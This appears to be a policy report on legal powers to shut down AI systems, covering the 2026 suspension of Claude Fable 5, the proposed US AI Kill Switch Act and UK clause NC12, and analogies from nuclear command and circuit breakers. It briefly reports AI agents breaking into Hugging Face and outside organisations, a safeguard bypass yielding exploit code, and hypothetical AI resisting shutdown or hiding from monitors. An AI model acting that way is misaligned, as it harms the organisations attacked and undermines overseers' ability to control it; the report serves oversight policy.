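In the United States, the power to order people to stay at home belongs mainly to the states. California's governor issued the first statewide order against COVID-19 on 19 March 2020, and about 40 states followed within weeks. The federal government can quarantine people with certain diseases and make rules to stop infection from crossing state lines. But the Supreme Court read that rule-making power narrowly in 2021, when it ended a federal ban on evictions. That power would therefore be a weak basis for a national sheltering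 order, and a president who wanted one would have to persuade the governors.

Courts usually review such orders after people have obeyed them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, about seven weeks after the first one took effect. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency declaration for its March 2020 lockdown. If a false alarm lasted a few days, a court would probably rule only after the harm was done.

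### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a much more general power to make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Welfare here includes communications and supplies of energy, food and money. The regulations must also be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate.

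Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a British minister could probably order data centres to switch off or the whole population to stay at home. No government has used the act's emergency powers, and ministers relied on a 1984 public health act for the 2020 lockdown. For the internet, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the regulator suspend a network provider's service to protect public safety or national security. Proposed amendments to British law would add a power that names AI.

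The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power concerns models on the European market, so it could well exclude a model that a company was still testing in an American laboratory, as in the Hugging Face incident. The Commission can't cut a data centre's electricity or order people indoors, which are matters for the member states.

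| Power | Holder | Trigger | Duration | Review | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy secretary, after a presidential declaration | Attack or solar storm that endangers the grid | 15 days, renewable with a new presidential finding | President must justify the declaration to Congress | None known |
| US Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | War, electricity shortage or similar emergency | No general limit; 90 days, renewable, where an order may conflict with environmental law | Courts | Often, including January and May 2026 |
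| US Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or threat of war for cables, any national emergency for radio | For cables, up to six months after the threat ends | Courts; Congress can set an earlier end for cable orders | Second World War |
| US emergency economic powers | President | Extraordinary threat largely from abroad | One year, renewable | Congress and courts | Dozens of times |
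| US state emergency laws | Governors and health officials | Usually a disaster or epidemic | Varies by state | State courts, and some legislatures | Most states in 2020 |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Serious threat to welfare, environment or security | 30 days, or seven days after reaching Parliament if it doesn't approve | Parliament and courts | Never |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Broken rules or a serious systemic risk | No fixed limit | EU courts | No known restriction |

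### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order under export-control law, which normally governs what companies may send abroad, took two AI models offline worldwide within hours. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the signatory as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

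The government did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes, which left little time to find another solution. An official who issues a narrow order at short notice may therefore cause a much wider shutdown.

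The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, effective immediately. This one applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

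It is doubtful that either power covers the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology to them. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). The department itself had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best argument is that a rival could train its own model on enough of Fable's answers. But people can also reconstruct human-readable source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. According to the essay, sanctions law is an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred controls on "informational materials". An Anthropic customer with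 employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter contained none of this. Reuters reported in the Miami Herald that Lutnick did mention the fear of use by foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

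The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the demonstration was almost no evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because Amazon would have got the same result from an ordinary model. A defender of the order could reply that somebody had got past the safeguards within days, so a worse bypass might follow. Neither the government nor Amazon has published evidence that would settle this, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests.

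Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks rather than a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre later tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the order and said the law didn't require such a review.

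On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The suspension lasted 18 days. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, argues that it hurt the people defending computers against attack, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered.

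Rozenshtein called the order a kill switch without standards and urged Congress to create a proper process. The order would also have been a poor tool against loss of control, because the models' weights stayed on the servers, Anthropic's other models kept running, and American staff could legally have kept using Fable. It worked because the company obeyed it and could still switch its models off.

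### When companies stop themselves

Companies can stop their own models on much weaker evidence than a government would need, because they bear most of the immediate cost and don't have to prove that a legal trigger has been met. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused again in September after a model reached the Internet. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

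The companies announced all of these pauses as their own decisions, but junior staff may have the first chance to stop an incident. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June. The company later adopted a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which makes pausing the default for on-call staff.

A voluntary pause also covers only what the company controls. OpenAI could switch off its own agents, but it did not control the files they had stored with an outside service. And because the pause was voluntary, OpenAI could have decided against it.

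### How one manager cleared the sky

On 11 September 2001, an operational official ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given that order before, and almost everyone obeyed it. The official was Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Virginia. Hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m., and controllers in New York and Boston had begun stopping traffic in their areas. The command centre halted take-offs nationwide at about 9:25. Sliney gave the order to land after the centre learned from the news at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon.

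The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reported that about 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta later said he had given the order, but the commission credits Sliney. If Sliney had waited for a cabinet member's approval, more aircraft would have stayed in the air while officials looked for someone who could give it.

Sliney could act quickly partly because the evidence was public and unmistakable. His staff could also reach every control centre, and pilots follow controllers' instructions every day. Landing a plane early is expensive but rarely kills anyone, so the threshold for acting was low. An official who had to stop an AI would have none of these advantages. No control centre has a line to every data centre, and data centre operators aren't used to taking orders from one.

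Sliney gave the order quickly, but landing the other planes may not have prevented any attack. The last hijacked plane crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. Sliney couldn't have known it was the last, and controllers were still receiving false reports of other hijackings.

### Servers in other countries

Closing American airspace also required help from Canada, which let more than 200 flights heading for the United States land there. A country that ordered a compute shutdown would similarly need other governments to act, because its officials have no authority over servers abroad.

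The United States has more reach than most countries because many leading AI companies are American. Lutnick's letter took Fable away from users in every country, whereas a European government could only have blocked access to it within its own territory. But the letter had no effect on Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic's tests found could also reproduce the exploit code. If an AI had already copied itself to computers in several countries, each government would need its own legal power to act, and the AI could keep running wherever the government was slowest.

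After a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a wider dialogue on AI, with the next meeting by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the two countries would share.

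By mid-November the channel still didn't appear to be operating. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as under development.

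The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the planned channel between the US and China to carry notifications. It would not give either side the power to shut down the other's computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a notification was an AI agent breaking into systems in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the break-in there might have called for a warning under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

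Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise officials might have nothing to pass on, as in the early weeks of the OpenAI case. The warning would also have to reach the people on duty, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch evidently did not.

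## Proposed laws for shutting down AI systems

In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would let a senior official order the shutdown of an AI system. The American bill would fill a gap in federal law, while the British amendments would mainly make ministers' existing emergency powers more specific and require data centres to prepare for those powers to be used.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

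Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, as the government would have no switch of its own, and officials could then check that the company had complied.

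The bill applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, but only if the operator offers them to outside users and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. A company that first sold a powerful model this year would be exempt until next year, and one that only used its models internally would stay exempt. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, so the final scope could be quite different.

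Companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider milder steps when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The last of these could make a false alarm much less disruptive, because most customers would still have a working service.

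Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
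- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than researchers do. A coding assistant that cheats to pass its user's tests is pursuing an unintended goal, so the bill, read literally, covers the incident even if the user notices at once and closes the program. The main protection against an excessive order is the requirement that it be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

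The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. But the words "has occurred" rule out an order based on an incident that is only about to happen. The secretary could require companies to be ready to take milder measures earlier, on evidence of a "credible risk".

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that incident. However, the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The breach may have hastened the bill's introduction, but it can't have shaped that text. This may be why the text fits the breach poorly.

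Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles, one of which is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's production systems were not. OpenAI could still rely on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

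Excluding tests makes sense because testers deliberately provoke sabotage and concealment, and a company that had to report each time it succeeded might test less. A better exclusion would cover only behavior that stays inside the test environment, and would end once the system reaches computers the tester doesn't control.

The other obstacle is that the bill covers companies that sell access to their systems, while Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI had not released the model involved. (The sponsors' announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.) The bill is unclear about whether each system counts separately or all of a company's large systems count together. Under the first reading, a developer isn't covered for an unreleased model, because the model has no revenue. Under the second,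 OpenAI's sales of other models would be enough. Congress should settle this, because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released yet.

Even without these obstacles, the government might have heard too late. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. If the takeover had counted as a covered incident, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the intruders. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

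The sponsors also cited Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Researchers had found a way around its safeguards, probably in structured testing, but nobody had alleged that Fable sabotaged a shutdown, hid from its monitors or killed anyone. The bill would therefore have given the government little basis for an order, and officials would still have needed export-control law to issue one.

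### The British amendments

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as new clause 12 (NC12). The bill updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. The clause, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have allowed the government to make regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in them. Had the clause been enacted, the power would not have existed until the government made those regulations.

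The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the harm occurred. The power would apply whether the AI acted alone or a person directed it, so the minister could use it before knowing which.

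NC12 has a gap similar to the American one. It covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that the clause would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. As written, the clause probably wouldn't help until the developer had released the system.

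Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the clause, but the government did not, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. There, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed another amendment that would give ministers powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he called it a "vital safety net" and stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort.

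The government objects that Britain can't simply turn AI off. That is true of a model on American servers, or one that has already copied itself onto private computers, so a British shutdown would often be incomplete. But closing a data centre in Britain could still help if the AI were attacking from there.

The government's own amendments include a narrower power. Under a clause in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could issue a vendor direction ordering an essential service to stop using or disable another company's product if its use could create a national security risk. The supplier could be based anywhere. This power appears broad enough to make an electricity company disconnect an AI model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

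On 19 October the UK government added a clause on AI to the bill, which had reached its last substantive stage for amendments and was due for debate on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down.

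### Orders, appeals and restarts

The American bill and NC12 also differ in what happens once an official gives an order.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The company operating the AI system | Data centre operators |
| Proportionality | Required | Not mentioned |
| Report to legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
| Challenge | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, answer within five days, and a federal appeals court | The High Court can cancel measures or award compensation |
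| Time limit on the order | None | None |
| Conditions for restarting | None | Report the incident and prevent a recurrence |
| Exercises | Not required | Required regularly |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Criminal offence, with no penalty specified |

In the American bill, a petition to the secretary doesn't suspend the order, and it fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before it had an answer. NC12 provides for operators to go to the High Court only when officials step in to enforce compliance, for example by closing a building. An operator that had obeyed the original direction might have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

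NC12's restart conditions are sensible after a real attack but could prolong a shutdown caused by a false alarm, because an operator can't prevent the recurrence of something that never happened. The regulations would need to let officials restore service as soon as they found an innocent explanation.

NC12 would make operators install what they need to obey a shutdown order, set up a secure line to the minister and rehearse. These exercises are probably the clause's most useful addition to existing British law, because ministers can make emergency regulations in a few hours but can't build equipment or train staff that quickly.

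### Three hypothetical cases

The table applies the legal tests to three invented cases. In each, the AI is a commercial system that the American bill covers and many people in Britain use.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Vendor direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system interferes with a shutdown command, engineers cut its power, and nobody is hurt | Permits an order at once | Probably doesn't | Could make essential services stop using it |
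| A cyberattack of unknown origin spreads through water and power systems within hours | Not until the secretary finds that a covered system was involved | As soon as there are reasonable grounds to suspect AI, provided they amount to belief | Not until officials identify a risky product |
| A faulty monitor reports that the system hid its actions | Permits an order if the secretary believes the report | Not on that report alone | Possible, if the minister sees a national security risk |

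The American bill allows the earliest action when an AI resists shutdown. An order to suspend the system and look for other copies would seem proportionate, and it would come while a shutdown was most likely to work. The same resistance in a structured test would not be a covered incident. Under NC12, the minister would also need reason to expect a catastrophe, and a single system resisting shutdown wouldn't provide that.

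Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could give an order only to the company whose system caused the incident. In the cyberattack, the secretary would have nobody to order until investigators found the source, and couldn't tell every AI company to pause while they looked. In RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents, attribution took a week. Even with the source known, the bill wouldn't authorise a national compute shutdown unless each company had an incident of its own.

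NC12 is much broader in this respect. Once the minister has reasonable grounds to believe there is an emergency, the clause lets them shut down "data centres", and it doesn't limit this to the ones involved. A minister could lawfully close many data centres because one of them might contain the AI, though a court would probably expect the response to be proportionate.

English law generally treats reasonable grounds to believe something as a higher standard than reasonable grounds to suspect it, but neither corresponds to a fixed probability. If a court required at least a 25 percent chance, its threshold would be more than 1,000 times the action threshold of 0.02 percent in the earlier example of a national shutdown. The legal test would then forbid some shutdowns that the formula recommends. Lawmakers could reasonably choose a lower standard for an order to suspend one AI system, because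 much less is at stake, but neither proposal varies the standard with the size of the action.

The American bill and NC12 would treat a false alert differently. The American bill requires that an incident has occurred, so a company could argue in court that the secretary's finding was wrong. Under NC12, the test is what the minister had reasonable grounds to believe. If a false alert did meet that test, for instance by reporting that an AI had taken over several power stations, the shutdown would be lawful even though nothing had happened. This protects an official who acts honestly on good evidence, but leaves the operator dependent on compensation.

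### Waiting for harm

A trigger based on harm produces fewer false alarms because damage must occur first. A faulty monitor's false reports of escapes could not set off the American bill's ten-death trigger, however many it made.

Waiting for damage to reach a set threshold delays the shutdown. If the damage from an attack started at $1 million and doubled every six hours, it would reach $100 million after about 40 hours. If the company then took another 12 hours to carry out the order, the damage would grow to $400 million. Estimating the losses also takes time. Parametrix took five days to publish its estimate for the CrowdStrike crash.

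Harm does not show that an AI is out of control. If an ordinary fault in an AI system caused an outage as costly as Amazon's in October 2025, the damage would pass $100 million within about two hours, and the incident would qualify even if engineers already knew how to fix the fault.

The sabotage and concealment triggers avoid most of the delay, but they depend on evidence that monitors can get wrong. A law could address this by limiting how drastic a response each trigger allows. For example, interference with a shutdown command might justify suspending one system, while any measure that would cut off hospitals or other essential services would also need independent confirmation.

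### The case for and against

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue ones. The suspension of Fable 5 supports his argument, because officials had to rely on export-control law that wasn't written for such cases. Under the bill, officials would have to identify a listed incident, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress.

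Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The 15-day reporting period and the need to identify the company responsible support his view. However, companies would have to keep a working shutdown mechanism before any emergency, and could use it without waiting for an order. Some incidents also develop slowly. There were warning signs at OpenAI for weeks before the July breach, and the important delay was in recognising them.

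He also thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the power or create new problems with it. The Fable case shows that a government can already take a model offline on disputed evidence. The bill's conditions would be an improvement if they replaced that power, but the bill leaves export-control law unchanged, so officials could choose whichever power was easier to use.

Thierer's most interesting objection is that companies would treat the legal minimum as a target, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety" when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Annual updates to the rules could raise the minimum, and a minimum still helps if some companies would do less without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 without such a law, which suggests that leading companies sometimes do more than the law requires. Nobody yet knows whether they would do less once a law defined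 what was enough.

Thierer also disputes the lesson of the July breach, saying that by most accounts the system did what its operators directed. The agents were told to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face. Still, if a court agreed with Thierer, the breach might not count as a loss-of-control scenario under the bill, because the system wouldn't have been pursuing an unintended goal.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that firms that build their services on a model could have trouble operating if the government ordered it offline. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider backups and earlier versions, but it doesn't guarantee either, and companies don't have to notify users until after the order arrives.

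Miotti argues that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a kill switch is necessary but solves only half the problem, because foreign technology companies could themselves cut off British services. Civo would gain business if Britain relied less on foreign providers. In June the Commons rejected a proposal for a government strategy on this dependence by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

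Smith draws a different conclusion from Britain's dependence on foreign models. She cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain, and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. She fears that the October clause would make this worse. Defenders use the newest models to find security flaws, so delays could make Britain easier to attack. Her objection applies more to routine testing duties than to a shutdown power that ministers might never use.

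Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A permanent restriction like this needs a different justification from an emergency power.

On 26 November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it didn't, he would have to reintroduce the bill, probably with better prospects, because House Democrats would control the chamber and had elected him to their fourth-highest post. He was also drafting a broader bill on testing and auditing AI, and opposed any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules. The rival FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block stricter state rules on audits,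 risk disclosure and incident reporting.

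## Delegated and automatic triggers, and guards against misuse

The American bill and the British clause would leave the decision to one senior official. That could be too slow against an AI that spreads within an hour, and it would give one person a power that is easy to abuse. The alternatives are to require several people to agree, to let a lower official act under conditions set in advance (pre-delegation), or to let a machine act without human approval.

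### How nuclear powers divided the decision

Governments have used or considered all four designs to control nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a proper order and never to work otherwise, and most measures that help with one make the other harder. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from firing a missile, but it also stops a loyal officer who can't get the code because an attack has destroyed the capital. A compute shutdown has the same difficulty, because it has to work when the usual communication lines are down but must not work for a hacker.

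In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president would normally consult advisers, but no law requires their consent. Officers further down the chain of command use codes to check that the order is genuine. This system is fast and keeps generals from starting a war, but it does little to guard against a president who is mistaken or irrational. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

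Lower in the chain of command, the two-person rule requires two officers in a launch centre to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to send the same command. This makes it very hard for one officer to launch a missile alone. But all the officers act on the same order, so the extra keys give no protection if the president gave it because of a false alarm.

President Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces. In 1957 he approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy and Johnson nevertheless kept the policy.

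Instructions written in advance can also lead to the wrong action. According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012, standing instructions from the 1960s called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They applied even if the attack was accidental or China had not taken part. President Johnson changed them in October 1968 to allow a limited response.

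The Soviet Union came closest to an automatic trigger with Perimeter, a system of rockets that entered service in the mid-1980s and would radio launch orders to Soviet missiles while flying over them. Most public information about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer, and from interviews in David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. By their account, the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the rockets. Designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders don't know how it works now or whether people still make the final decision.

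Yarynich thought the Soviet Perimeter system made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Similarly, if data centres disconnected their AI systems whenever they lost contact with the systems' supervisors, officials might be able to wait longer before ordering wider action.

The table is a judgment about how the four designs would compare for a drastic defensive action.

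| Design | Speed | False alarms | Missed alarms | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Minutes, if somebody can reach the leader | Depend on one person's judgment | Likely if the leader is unreachable or deceived | High |
| Several who must agree | Slower, especially at night | Fewer | More, if agreement has to be unanimous | Low, unless one person appoints them all |
| Pre-delegation | Minutes, even if the capital is cut off | More, because a lower official may see only part of the situation | Fewer | Moderate, since more people hold the power but written conditions limit it |
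| Automatic trigger | Seconds or less | Depend on the sensor, with nobody to notice an obvious mistake | Few for the failure it measures, many for others | High for anyone who can fake a reading or change the settings |

### Two votes out of three

Suppose three officials judge each alarm, and each would approve a shutdown for 10 percent of false alarms and reject it for 10 percent of real threats. If a shutdown needs two approvals and the officials make their mistakes independently, exactly two are wrong for 2.7 percent of false alarms (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three are wrong for 0.1 percent, so they approve a needless shutdown for 2.8 percent. By the same calculation, they miss 2.8 percent of real threats. Requiring a majority therefore reduces both errors compared with relying on one official, while requiring unanimity reduces needless shutdowns but increases missed threats.

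The last two columns of the next table assume that half of each official's mistakes come from a misleading briefing that all three have read.

| Who must approve | Needless approvals, independent | Missed threats, independent | Needless approvals, shared briefing | Missed threats, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
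| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

With the shared briefing, requiring two votes out of three still reduces both errors, but only by about two-fifths. Adding more officials can't bring either error below 5 percent, because a misleading briefing would mislead all of them. Giving one official evidence from a different source, such as a power company's meters, would help more. Majority voting also increases errors if each member is usually wrong. For example, if three cautious officials would each reject 60 percent of real threats, a majority vote would reject about 65 percent.

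The same problem arises when automated systems vote. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks in every run, 12 in only some runs and 20 in none, so it caught at least 23 percent in an average run. If its misses had been independent, about three attacks would have escaped all ten runs, rather than 20. Running the same monitor again is therefore a poor substitute for using a different one.

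Officials also have to be reachable. If each has an 80 percent chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that two particular officials both answer is 64 percent. The chance that at least two answer is 90 percent with a pool of three and above 99 percent with a pool of five. But the first three to answer should decide, and the caller mustn't be free to keep telephoning until two people say yes. If all five considered a false alarm independently, the chance that at least two would approve is about 8 percent, nearly as high as for one official alone.

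### Three automatic systems that people accept

US stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 percent each halt trading for 15 minutes, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 percent halts it until the next day. The exchanges introduced the first version after the crash of October 1987, and the present limits halted trading four times in March 2020.

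A halt gives traders time to find out what is happening, but it doesn't remove their reasons for selling. It can also add one, because people who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent in January 2016. The halts closed its markets early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator suspended the system that night.

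A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when instruments detect a problem such as too much power or too little coolant. Several instruments measure each quantity, and usually at least two must detect the problem to trigger a shutdown. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the magnets lose electricity, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction in a few seconds.

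In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey because two circuit breakers, one meant as a backup for the other, both stuck after poor maintenance. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute. At Fukushima in 2011, the automatic shutdown worked, but the fuel kept producing heat, as it always does for some time, so the reactors were safe only while the cooling pumps had electricity. The tsunami then disabled the pumps' power supply, and three reactors melted down.

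Automatic load shedding protects a power grid by disconnecting some customers. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Relays at local substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers when it drops to preset levels. They act within a fraction of a second, without instructions from a control room. In Britain on 9 August 2019, relays cut off about a million customers after a lightning strike and the loss of several generators. Power was back within about 45 minutes, but some trains had shut down because of the low frequency and needed a technician to restart them, so passengers were stuck for hours.

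Load shedding couldn't prevent the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025. The relays disconnected customers as designed, but the collapse had begun with excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

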